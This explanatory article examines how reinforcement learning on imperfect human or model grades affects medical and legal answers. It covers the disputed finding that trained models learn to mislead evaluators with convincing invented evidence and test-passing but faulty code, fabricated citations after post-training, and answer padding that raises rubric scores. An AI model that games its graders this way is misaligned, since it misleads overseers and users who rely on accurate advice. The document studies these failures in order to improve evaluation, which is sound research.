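| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues highlight rises of 24.1 percent for reading and 18.3 percent for programming, which are therefore percentage points. In all three settings, evaluators approved the trained models' answers more often, though these were hardly more correct. Less effort doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes for reading both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

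The trained models' errors were harder to find. In the reading task, these models supported wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. One trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but it was easier to read and failed the evaluator's first test.

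As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect reward. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the change.

The calculation of the reward gap used a constant detection rate, but in this experiment training lowered that rate. If a developer collects new grades from each version of a model, the decline could compound. With a detection rate of 35 percent, graders choose B 47 percent of the time and the reward model scores A higher. If training made errors subtle enough to reduce the rate to 20 percent, graders would choose B more often than A in the next round.

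### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect could come from faults in the setup. During training for the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward plausible arguments but not check them. The policy received only the beginning of the story. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. A policy that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing more convincingly.

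The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the story again, accuracy improved little, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

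This is good evidence that the original result depends on details of the setup, but it covers only one of the three settings. No people judged the new answers, so nobody knows whether evaluators would still accept more of the repaired model's remaining errors. In programming, the training setup also cut off about a third of the prompts, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that effect.

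The original authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who can't check a long reference in limited time. They also noted that popular training software commonly shortens texts.

For medical answers, how realistic the setup is depends on the fact in question. A reward model that scores answer B usually has no access to a drug handbook, much as Wen and colleagues' reward models had no access to the story. But it may have learned the right dose in earlier training, and so may the policy. If both have, the repaired experiment is the better guide, and training could make answers more accurate. If the dose is so obscure that neither has, the original experiment is the better guide.

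### From students to physicians and lawyers

No published experiment seems to have repeated this test by training a model on the grades of physicians or lawyers and then measuring whether they miss more of its errors. Physicians do miss errors, and some prefer fuller answers. Reward models sometimes favour inaccurate text, and the students in one disputed experiment became easier to mislead. These are separate findings, so it is an inference that training on professionals' grades would have the same effect. Experts might be harder to mislead because they know more, or easier if the remaining errors can only be found by looking something up.

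Indirect evidence on law and medicine comes from invented citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medical literature. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for sources also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in most of the base models they came from. A control that asked for answers of similar length but no citations suggests that asking for sources had an effect beyond that of asking for a longer answer.

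Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether they existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86 percent of the time, mainly because those answers cited more sources. A lawyer who grades by the number of citations would also prefer them.

But this preference model was a demonstration, and no one used it to train the models in the study. Those models may instead have invented citations because post-training had taught them to follow instructions, including instructions to cite sources. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but the data didn't show this. The study's conclusion on whether rewards cause the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". To settle it, researchers would have to change the reward, for instance by training one model on the grades of lawyers who open every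 cited case and another on the grades of lawyers working at their usual speed.

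## Checking answers claim by claim

In the worked example, training favoured the correct answer A only if graders noticed the wrong dose in B more than about 31 percent of the time. One way to raise that rate is to have graders judge one claim at a time, with a source beside it, rather than the whole page at once.

### Turning a page of advice into verdicts

First, a person or a language model splits the answer into claims, each of which is either true or false. The next step is to search for evidence on each claim in a drug handbook, a database of research abstracts or the open web. A grader, or a judge model in automated versions, then reads the claim and the evidence and records a verdict. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of claims from language models' medical answers, allows five verdicts: supported, partially supported, refuted, uncertain and not applicable. Finally, the developer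 combines the verdicts into a score for the answer.

Splitting answer B well produces the claim "an elderly patient with reduced kidney function should take this drug at the ordinary dose". The search finds the handbook's entry on kidney function, and the physician sees two different doses side by side. The physician no longer has to remember the right dose or suspect the sentence is wrong. If each claim takes 30 seconds to judge this way, an answer with 30 claims takes 15 minutes, compared with 90 minutes at three minutes per lookup.

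Splitting an answer into claims carelessly can hide the error. If the claim is only "doctors treat urinary infections with this drug at this dose", it matches the handbook, because the dose is right for most patients, even though the advice is wrong for this one. Checking claim by claim also misses omissions, such as danger signs the answer should have mentioned.

The scores also depend on how the verdicts are combined. If the score is the share of claims that are supported, B gets 29 out of 30, or 97 percent, and A, which has five claims, gets 100 percent. But if the physician wrongly disputes one claim in A, its score falls to 80 percent and B scores higher. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the wrong dose alone reduces B's score to zero. But this rule penalizes long answers even when they are correct. If a checker wrongly disputes 5 percent of true claims, an error-free answer with five claims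 passes 77 percent of the time, while one with 30 claims passes only 21 percent of the time.

### Whole answers and single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), first released as LongQAEval, is the most direct test of having physicians grade answers in parts. The researchers took 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, along with the answers from the app's doctors, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each write another answer to every question. Six physicians hired through Upwork graded the 300 answers, with three grading each one. They graded some answers as a whole. For the others, they graded six sampled sentences one at a time, each highlighted with the rest of the answer still visible.

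The experiment tests only the effect of splitting answers into claims, because the physicians received a guide to the criteria but no evidence for each claim. The table shows agreement as Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders who guess would choose every grade equally often.

| Measure | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
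| Agreement on whether it communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Correctness score, physicians' answers | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Correctness score, GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Correctness score, Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grading time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

The most telling change is in the scores for physicians' answers, which were the shortest of the three kinds. Graders gave these answers clearly lower marks for correctness than the models' answers when they read them whole, but found almost nothing wrong when they judged them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that graders confuse length with information, and that judging one sentence at a time helps them separate accuracy from elaboration. Some graders may also have marked short answers down for omissions, although the guide defines correctness by evidence, justified certainty and logic, and puts requested details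 under relevance.

The rise in agreement is weaker evidence. On a three-point scale, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one third. Two graders who each marked a random 97 percent of sentences as correct would agree on about 94 percent of them, which gives a kappa of about 0.91. The physicians gave nearly every sentence a high mark, so they could reach 0.90 without noticing the same errors. LeMAJ's experiment on contract answers has the same weakness.

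Nobody planted errors or checked the physicians' verdicts, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. The 460 seconds come to about 77 seconds per sentence, which rarely leaves time to look anything up. When physicians regraded six answers at the end of the study, they repeated their correctness grades 97.2 percent of the time for whole answers and 86.4 percent for sentences. Sentence grading was also less consistent for relevance (63.9 percent, against 86.1 for whole answers), but more consistent for communicating risks (66.7 percent, against 47.2). Six answers are too few to settle how sentence grading affects consistency.

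Agreement on relevance fell because relevance depends on how the parts of an answer work together. In B, the advice on allergies doesn't answer the doctor's question about treating this patient, but a careful colleague might include it. Three physicians can easily agree that the whole answer addresses the question and still disagree about that sentence. Judging whether an answer communicates risks is even harder, because graders have to think of the warnings it should contain. When the researchers combined the sentence grades into one verdict per answer, agreement on risks fell from 0.43 to 0.27, which erased nearly all of its modest gain.

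### What happens when graders sample

Bologna and colleagues paid graders $25 an hour, so grading an answer as a whole cost about $1.66 and grading it sentence by sentence cost about $3.19. Grading only three sentences took about as long as grading the answer as a whole, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from six sentences. The researchers therefore recommend grading a sample of sentences to save money.

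Checking a random sample of sentences works for comparing models on average, but it will usually miss a single dangerous sentence. If answer B has 20 sentences and graders check three at random, they will see the wrong dose 15 percent of the time. Across 1,000 such answers, they would catch about 150 wrong doses, enough to estimate how common the error is, but would miss the other 850.

The effect on training depends on what happens to those answers. Suppose graders always catch an error in a sentence they sample, and the developer settles ties with an overall preference that favours B 70 percent of the time. B then wins 60 percent of comparisons. If graders sample six sentences, B wins 49 percent, so even the study's full sample would barely favour A.

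Checking the sentences with the most potential for harm would help more than checking sentences at random. A grader who always checked doses, interactions and contraindications would reach B's error however long the answer was. The filter in *MedFact* selects claims by popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness. A kidney dose would rank high on impact but probably low on popularity, so a filter for medical training data would need to give impact most of the weight.

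Bologna and colleagues also warn that grading each sentence separately can miss errors that appear only when sentences are read together, such as dosage errors. One sentence might state a reasonable single dose and another a reasonable number of doses per day, while the daily total is too high.

### Why medical advice is hard to split

Many sentences contain several claims, so most automated systems split answers further. The usual method comes from FActScore, a 2023 system that breaks a text into the smallest statements that can stand alone. This suits biographies, where a date of birth is true or false regardless of the next sentence. Medical advice depends more on context. "If the fever lasts more than two days, call your doctor" is a single instruction, and dropping the condition changes it. Whether a recommendation such as "Consider a urine culture" is right depends on the patient and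 the guideline.

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of splitting answers into claims that is designed for such text. Its first version (2025) introduced AskDocsAI, a collection of free-form medical answers that doctors wrote and a language model rewrote. The researchers developed the method on AskDocsAI and then tested it on PUMA, whose answers are generally shorter and worse. The method can check each claim against a model's own knowledge, a custom set of references or a medical corpus, and this choice can change the verdict. Answer B's dose would pass a check against a model trained to treat the ordinary dose as safe for everyone, but a corpus without the right handbook page would leave it undecided.

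Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, argue that answers are now split into pieces that are too small. They started from 5,755 claims that physicians had marked true or false in 276 medical answers. Their annotators grouped these claims into 2,524 snippets, each of which keeps together the clauses needed to judge a point, such as a laboratory value with its normal range or a diagnosis with the findings behind it. Splitting "A because B" into A and B loses the link between them, which can be false even when both parts are true.

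Annotators judged each snippet twice, once as a general statement and once as advice for the patient in the question. The two verdicts differ for 124 snippets. The published error rates imply that about 100 of these were false in general but acceptable in context, and about 23 were true in general but wrong for the patient. The dose in answer B belongs to the second group. Annotators agreed less on the verdicts for the patient (kappa 0.47) than on the general ones (kappa 0.66).

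Grouping claims may cause a grader to overlook one false clause among several true ones. The annotators kept isolated false claims separate to prevent this, but they could see the physicians' verdicts. A developer with a new answer doesn't know which clause is false. This may partly explain why human-made snippets helped all six checking models in the study, while one automatic method of making snippets made four of them perform worse than they did with the smallest claims.

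### Automatic checkers against medical professionals

Iqbal and colleagues measure their checkers with an F1 score for false claims, which is high only if a checker catches most false claims and rarely flags true ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.32 on the smallest claims and 0.43 on snippets. A checker would also score about 0.43 on snippets if it caught half of the false ones and 38 percent of its flags were correct. Marking every snippet false would score about 0.24. The checkers therefore have some ability to detect false medical claims, but they are far from being able to replace a physician.

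Retrieval barely improved the overall score, although it is the step that should help most with checking a dose. GPT-5.4 scored 0.497 on the test set with searches of the web and PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and 0.491 without them. The score rose to 0.552 when the system judged only the 61 percent of snippets on which it was most confident. A developer could send the rest to physicians, but they would still have to judge 39 percent of the snippets. Iqbal and colleagues used a deliberately simple search, and a good drug handbook might work better for doses.

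*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark from the Chinese dataset of the same name, compared 20 models with three medical professionals. Half of the 2,116 short texts contained one error, and the task was to find it. The professionals located 66 percent of the errors on average, and 75 percent of the locations they marked were right. The best model had an F1 score of 0.69, against 0.70 for the professionals. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 88 percent of the errors when it reasoned step by step, but only 48 percent of the locations it marked were right. He, Huang and colleagues call this tendency "over-criticism" and found that it got worse when several models debated a text.

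The professionals' 66 percent is well above the 31 percent needed to favour answer A. But the rate doesn't transfer directly to long answers, because they were looking for a single error in a short text. The researchers had also removed texts that all seven of their filtering models got right. Retrieval helped the models here, but the search covered the verified source texts behind the benchmark, which is close to searching an answer key.

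Evidence doesn't always settle a claim, even for experts. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five clinical experts checked medical claims against abstracts of randomised trials, ten per claim. In the final round of five claims, their overall agreement on the abstracts was only 0.155. The published version (2026) attributes the difficulty to vague claims from social media, trials that don't quite address them and partly subjective labels. A dose is easier to check because a handbook gives the number, but graders who see the same evidence may still disagree about whether a supplement prevents infections.

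### Critics that flag possible errors

A critic is a model that points out possible faults in an answer, so that a person knows where to look. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed people model-written critiques of summaries. According to Recchia and colleagues, the critiques helped evaluators find about 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. But the evaluators could check a summary against its source text, which is much easier than checking medical advice. Newer critics can outperform individual people, but the benefit of combining the two is less certain. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people working with CriticGPT, a 2024 critic, did no better than the critic alone.

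A critic that flags nearly every claim will catch most errors but still be useless. For models that judge each step of a medical argument, *MedPRMBench* reports both how well they catch wrong steps and how well they avoid flagging correct ones. The last two columns of the table apply the reported rates to an answer with 30 claims, one of them false.

| Critic | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Expected flags among 30 claims | Chance that a flag is right |
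|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 25.2 | 3.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 1.1 | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's data | 75.7% | 95.2% | 2.1 | 35% |

QwQ-32B flagged 85.7 percent of the wrong steps but also 84.1 percent of the correct ones, so its flags carry almost no information. A claim picked at random from the 30 would be false 3.3 percent of the time, and a flagged claim would be false 3.4 percent of the time.

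The trained critic is far more useful. A grader would look up about two flagged claims on average, close to the two random lookups in the earlier example. With the same 15 percent chance of spotting the error from memory, the detection rate would rise from 21 to 79 percent, which would move B well below the break-even point.

This estimate is optimistic because researchers constructed the errors and trained the critic on others of the same kind. The critic caught 97.5 percent of altered numbers, but only 68.8 percent of missed safety checks and 53.4 percent of missing prerequisites. The dose in answer B would be harder to catch than an altered number because it is a familiar figure applied to the wrong patient.

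*MedPRMBench* also gives evidence that physicians' checking improves the training data. Eighty-six physicians reviewed and corrected the labels. When the researchers trained the critic on unreviewed data, the share of errors it caught was 6.55 percentage points lower. It also wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of error-free arguments, compared with 2.1 percent when trained on the reviewed data.

### Do graders just accept the critic's verdict?

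Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this by having workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdicts were right only about 60 percent of the time.

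Workers without help judged 69.3 percent of these sentences correctly, while those who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3 percent correctly. The second group did better than the first when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts made workers defer to it, despite a warning in the interface that it could be misleading. They were right on 84 to 86 percent of the sentences that the assistant judged correctly. On the sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments avoided the harm but brought no benefit.

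Seeing evidence also helped less as workers gained practice. When workers from the same pool returned for a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Physicians might resemble these practised workers because they already know the subject, but a handbook quotation still gives them a dose they don't know.

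In the trials of wrong diagnostic advice, physicians also deferred too often, but this evidence is less direct because they were solving cases, not grading answers. In the later trial, the physicians who did better saw traffic-light ratings of how much to trust the advice, with no argument for another diagnosis. A similar design for graders would highlight the dose in B and open the handbook page, but leave the verdict to the physician.

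Jain and colleagues got their best results by accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and using a majority vote of workers with quotations for the other sentences. This method was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the assistant alone. No person reviews the assistant's confident errors, so the method needs an assistant whose confidence is reliable.

### Training on claim verdicts

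A developer can also use the claim verdicts as a reward. Headings and a confident tone then earn the policy nothing, and the wrong dose lowers its reward whenever the checker catches it. The main danger is that the policy learns to make claims that are easy to support.

The strictest version gives a point only to answers with no unsupported claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this rule, with a judge model that extracts the claims and checks them against reference material. If each claim has a 2 percent chance of failing, an answer with five claims earns the point 90 percent of the time, and one with 30 claims earns it 55 percent of the time. On its own, the rule therefore favours answers that make few claims. The full reward also includes penalties for formatting and information density. The researchers removed the KL penalty,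 which other recipes use to limit how far the policy can move in response to the reward.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that when the reward covered factuality but not relevance, the model added true but less relevant statements rather than shortening its answers. In one version, the trained model's answers won only 36.9 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's, even though measured precision and detail had risen. Precision here is the share of claims with support, so adding true statements raises it without removing any errors.

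Adding a reward for relevance largely solved the padding problem. Precision rose by 23.1 percentage points and the amount of detail by 23 percent, and the trained model won 54.4 percent of comparisons. Putting more weight on detail brought the padding back. The trained model then made 88 percent more factual claims than the untrained model, and its precision was still 22 points higher, but it won only 45.7 percent of comparisons.

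So the answers became longer and, without a relevance reward, more general. In the running example, a policy could replace B's wrong dose with "the right dose depends on kidney function" and several true statements about urinary infections. That answer would be safer than B, but the doctor would still need the dose that A gives.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to prevent this drift by adding terms to the reward. It combines a checklist of facts, prepared before training, with a length penalty, which discourages padding, and a general reward model for readability and other qualities people prefer. But the general reward model was trained on preferences, so it could bring back some of the bias toward convincing answers that claim checking was meant to remove.

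Even an accurate checker can do poorly at picking the best answer. *MedPRMBench* generated 64 candidate solutions to each medical exam question and scored their steps with the trained critic. Weighting a majority vote by these scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over an ordinary vote, but choosing the single highest-scoring solution did worse than the ordinary vote in five of six settings. With 64 candidates, the top score can easily go to a solution whose errors the critic missed. Reinforcement learning may have the same problem, because it also pushes a policy towards the top scores.

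## Rubrics written by experts

A physician who checks answers claim by claim has to start again with every new answer. A rubric lets the physician do much of that work once, before there are any answers to grade. For the question about the urinary infection, the physician looks up the reduced dose, decides what else a good answer must contain, and writes these down as weighted criteria. A grader who doesn't know the correct dose can then check the dose in any answer against the rubric.

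If writing the rubric takes an hour, it costs $105 at Mercor's average rate. Spread over 100 answers to the same question, that is about $1 per answer, plus the cost of applying the criteria. Looking up all 30 claims in a single answer would cost about $158. A rubric also helps graders catch omissions, which checking claim by claim can't find. If the rubric lists danger signs, for example, the grader knows to check whether the answer mentions them. But the physician writing the rubric has to foresee what models will get wrong.

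### Scoring answers A and B

Suppose a physician writes six criteria for the running example, each for something a good answer should include, and neither answer lists the signs that the patient needs a hospital.

| Criterion | Points available | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable drug | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells the doctor to check kidney function before prescribing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| States how long treatment should last | 4 | 0 | 4 |
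| Names side effects to watch for | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Offers an alternative for patients with an allergy | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists signs that the patient needs a hospital | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the positive points available, so A gets 40 percent and B gets 64 percent. Every criterion is sensible and the grader applied each one correctly, but B still scores higher because none of the criteria concerns the dose.

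The physician could add a general criterion with a negative weight, such as "contains a medically inaccurate statement", that takes 8 points off any answer with that fault. The result would again depend on whether someone checks the dose. A grader who goes by a general impression of B would find no fault, and B would keep its 64 percent. A grader who looks up the dose would take off the 8 points, leaving B with 8 out of 25, or 32 percent, and A would win.

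A specific criterion removes most of that work. If the rubric takes off 8 points for "recommends the ordinary dose" and states what that dose is, B falls to 32 percent as soon as the grader reads the number. A penalty of 5 points would still leave B ahead, because it leads by 6 on the other criteria.

An answer can escape this penalty by giving no dose. To prevent that, the physician can also award 8 points for the correct reduced dose, which raises the points available to 33. A then scores 55 percent, B 24 percent, and a version of A without a dose 30 percent. An answer still earns 4 points for stating how long treatment should last, even if the length is wrong.

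### The criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics of this kind on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it. It has 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the answer follows instructions. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer with a negative total scores zero.

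*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 of the questions to test the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. The typical question had 12 criteria, and about 30 percent of all the criteria describe content to avoid. One of these takes off 8 points for advising a patient who has missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose. A similar criterion would catch the error in answer B.

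Physicians evidently foresaw some of the mistakes that models make. Where a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2 percent of Google's summaries contained it. That figure leaves out errors the physicians didn't foresee.

Agnoli and colleagues also estimated that the pages Google cited supported 56.7 percent of the statements they were cited for. A summary's accuracy score on the rubrics was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. Checking claims against citations and scoring with a rubric therefore seem to measure different things. A statement can be true even if the page it cites doesn't support it, and a false statement doesn't lower the rubric score if no criterion covers it.

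Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how the scoring works on answers from DR. INFO, a medical assistant made by their own company. In one conversation, a doctor asks about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding after receiving clotting factor, the blood protein that the patient lacks. Four criteria apply:

| Criterion | Points | DR. INFO's answer |
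|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor to call for help in the first one or two sentences | 10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the doctor to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | 7 | 7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | 8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of 25, so the score is zero. DR. INFO discussed the dosage without giving a figure and earned nothing for it. But the last criterion, as Ravichandran and colleagues print it, gives no figure either. An answer with a specific but wrong dose could earn all 8 points unless the grader knew the correct dose.

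### Comparing the judge model with physicians

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each one. To test the model, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions and compared the results.

In a random sample of 3,000 of these examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met", and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against the physicians and 0.681 for the physicians against one another. Physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a judge model that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, well below GPT-4.1.

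The comparison covers only 34 criteria, which HealthBench applies to many conversations. Most of the others, like the one about warfarin, apply to only one conversation. The comparison doesn't show whether a judge model applies those more reliably, because they name a concrete mistake, or less reliably, because they require more medical knowledge.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the judgments that OpenAI had collected for this comparison. The data cover 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. If two physicians each marked a random 77 percent of criteria as met, they would disagree about 35 percent of the time, so the observed rate corresponds to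 a kappa just under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness explained little of the disagreement among physicians. They divided the variance of the met and not-met labels between its possible sources. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4 percent and the identity of the criterion for 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

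Only part of the unexplained 81.8 percent is disagreement between physicians. Two physicians can agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, and the difference between the answers still counts as unexplained. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of the size of each part. With "met" coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, a pair that disagrees has a variance of 0.5. About 22 percent of pairs disagree, so the average variance within pairs is 0.11, or about 61 percent of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4 percent leaves about 59 of the 81.8 points as disagreement over particular answers. The other 23 or so are differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

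Medical specialty, the length of the answer and the meaning of the text did little or nothing to predict which cases would divide the physicians. Missing information was the clearest of the few predictors. For 8,526 cases, separate physician panels had already recorded whether the conversation left something uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
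|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that an answer should include that uncertainty. When the question left out facts about the patient, their odds of disagreeing more than doubled. The doctor in the running example never gave a figure for kidney function, so one grader may assume a mild reduction and another a severe one, and they may judge the same dose differently.

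A developer can fix this by adding the missing figure to the question or by stating in the rubric what graders should assume. The gain is uncertain because the study found only an association, and the uncertainty labels explained just 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency that would also appear if one physician regraded a case.

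### What the shared criteria leave unchecked

Most of the 34 shared criteria are about what a response should do. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to break the criteria into 74 smaller requirements and classify each as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a judgment about what is appropriate). By majority vote, 70.3 percent were normative. The exact figure is uncertain because the models' classifications agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.43), and the normative share ranged from 71 to 91 percent depending on the model.

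Such criteria can fail to check whether the facts in an answer are correct. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a doctor describes a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level keeps falling. DR. INFO suggests a combination of four drugs, if the resistance pattern allows. The rubric gives 5 points for an early, clear referral to emergency care and 5 for staying relevant without asking for unnecessary context. The answer met only the second criterion and scored 50 percent. It would probably have scored the same if one of the four drugs had been wrong.

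Referral may well deserve the points more than the drugs do, since a patient who is short of oxygen needs help at once. But a grader can check for a referral just by reading the answer, whereas checking the drugs requires medical knowledge or a lookup. A rubric made up mostly of criteria like referral will be quick to apply and produce scores that graders can defend, but a wrong detail elsewhere in the answer will go unnoticed.

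Some rubrics do cover every fact. In an example about a man with raised blood pressure, 5 of the 10 points depend on whether the note is factually correct, safe and complete. As with the general accuracy criterion for answer B, the reliability of those points depends on how well the grader checks the note.

Developers can measure factual errors separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a judge model with web access looked for false claims in answers to several sets of prompts, including difficult medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI reported both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. Answer B would count as faulty under the second measure because of one wrong dose, however many rubric points it had earned.

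### HealthBench Professional and the price of length

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests answers given to clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe it as 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. Meeting its criteria often requires specialist facts. In early tests of a system that Cruz and Rey-Blanco built for their employer, TietAI, 94 percent of the positive points it missed were for specialist knowledge. Physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals.

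A model can raise its score on a rubric by writing more, because each extra statement may meet another criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length. Some of the gain was probably deserved, because the longer answers also had more content.

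OpenAI now adjusts its scores for length. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, it acknowledges that developers could use length to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful. To estimate the effect, it ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. If *s* is the original score out of 100 and ℓ is the number of characters, the adjusted score is

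$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - p\,\frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

The penalty *p* is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for the original HealthBench, and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations. It is 0.20 for the shared criteria, such as referring a patient in time. Extra length therefore raises scores most on the difficult conversations and hardly at all on the shared criteria.

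Adjusting scores for answer length can erase a model's lead. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 before the adjustment, and both scored 49.6 after it. GPT-5.1 Instant's answers were 484 characters longer on average.

The adjustment has a large effect on models that write much longer answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted HealthBench Hard scores of 25.25 for KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers averaged about 1,700. Reversing the formula gives scores before adjustment of about 42 for KMed-31B and about 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the medical model went from slightly ahead to 16 points behind.

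The fairer result depends on what the extra 2,400 characters contained. The formula deducts as many points for a paragraph of padding as for an equally long warning that the patient needed. OpenAI also estimated the penalty from its own models, and another developer's model may gain more or less from longer answers. Because the formula gives a bonus for brevity, an empty answer that met no negative criteria would get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, not far below the 20.2 that GPT-5.3 Instant earned. Others have nevertheless adopted the method; *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional.

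The adjustment would still leave answer A behind answer B. Suppose A has 600 characters and B has 3,000. On the six-criterion rubric, where A scored 40 and B 64, the penalty from HealthBench Professional changes the scores to 44 and 61. Even the much larger penalty from HealthBench Hard leaves B ahead by 56 to 51. A penalty of more than 5 points per 500 characters would put A ahead, but only because A is shorter. Answer C, which is as long as B and gives the correct dose, would lose as many points as B.

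Scores also depend on the judge model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco had two models grade one version of their system on all 525 tasks. It scored 61.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 67.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That six-point gap is larger than the 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians that they report for their best version, a lead they treat as too small to be decisive.

### Errors in the criteria

If a physician writes a rubric criterion from memory and gets it wrong, every grader who applies it faithfully will repeat the mistake. Collecting more grades can't correct the mistake, because graders use the same rubric for every answer to a question.

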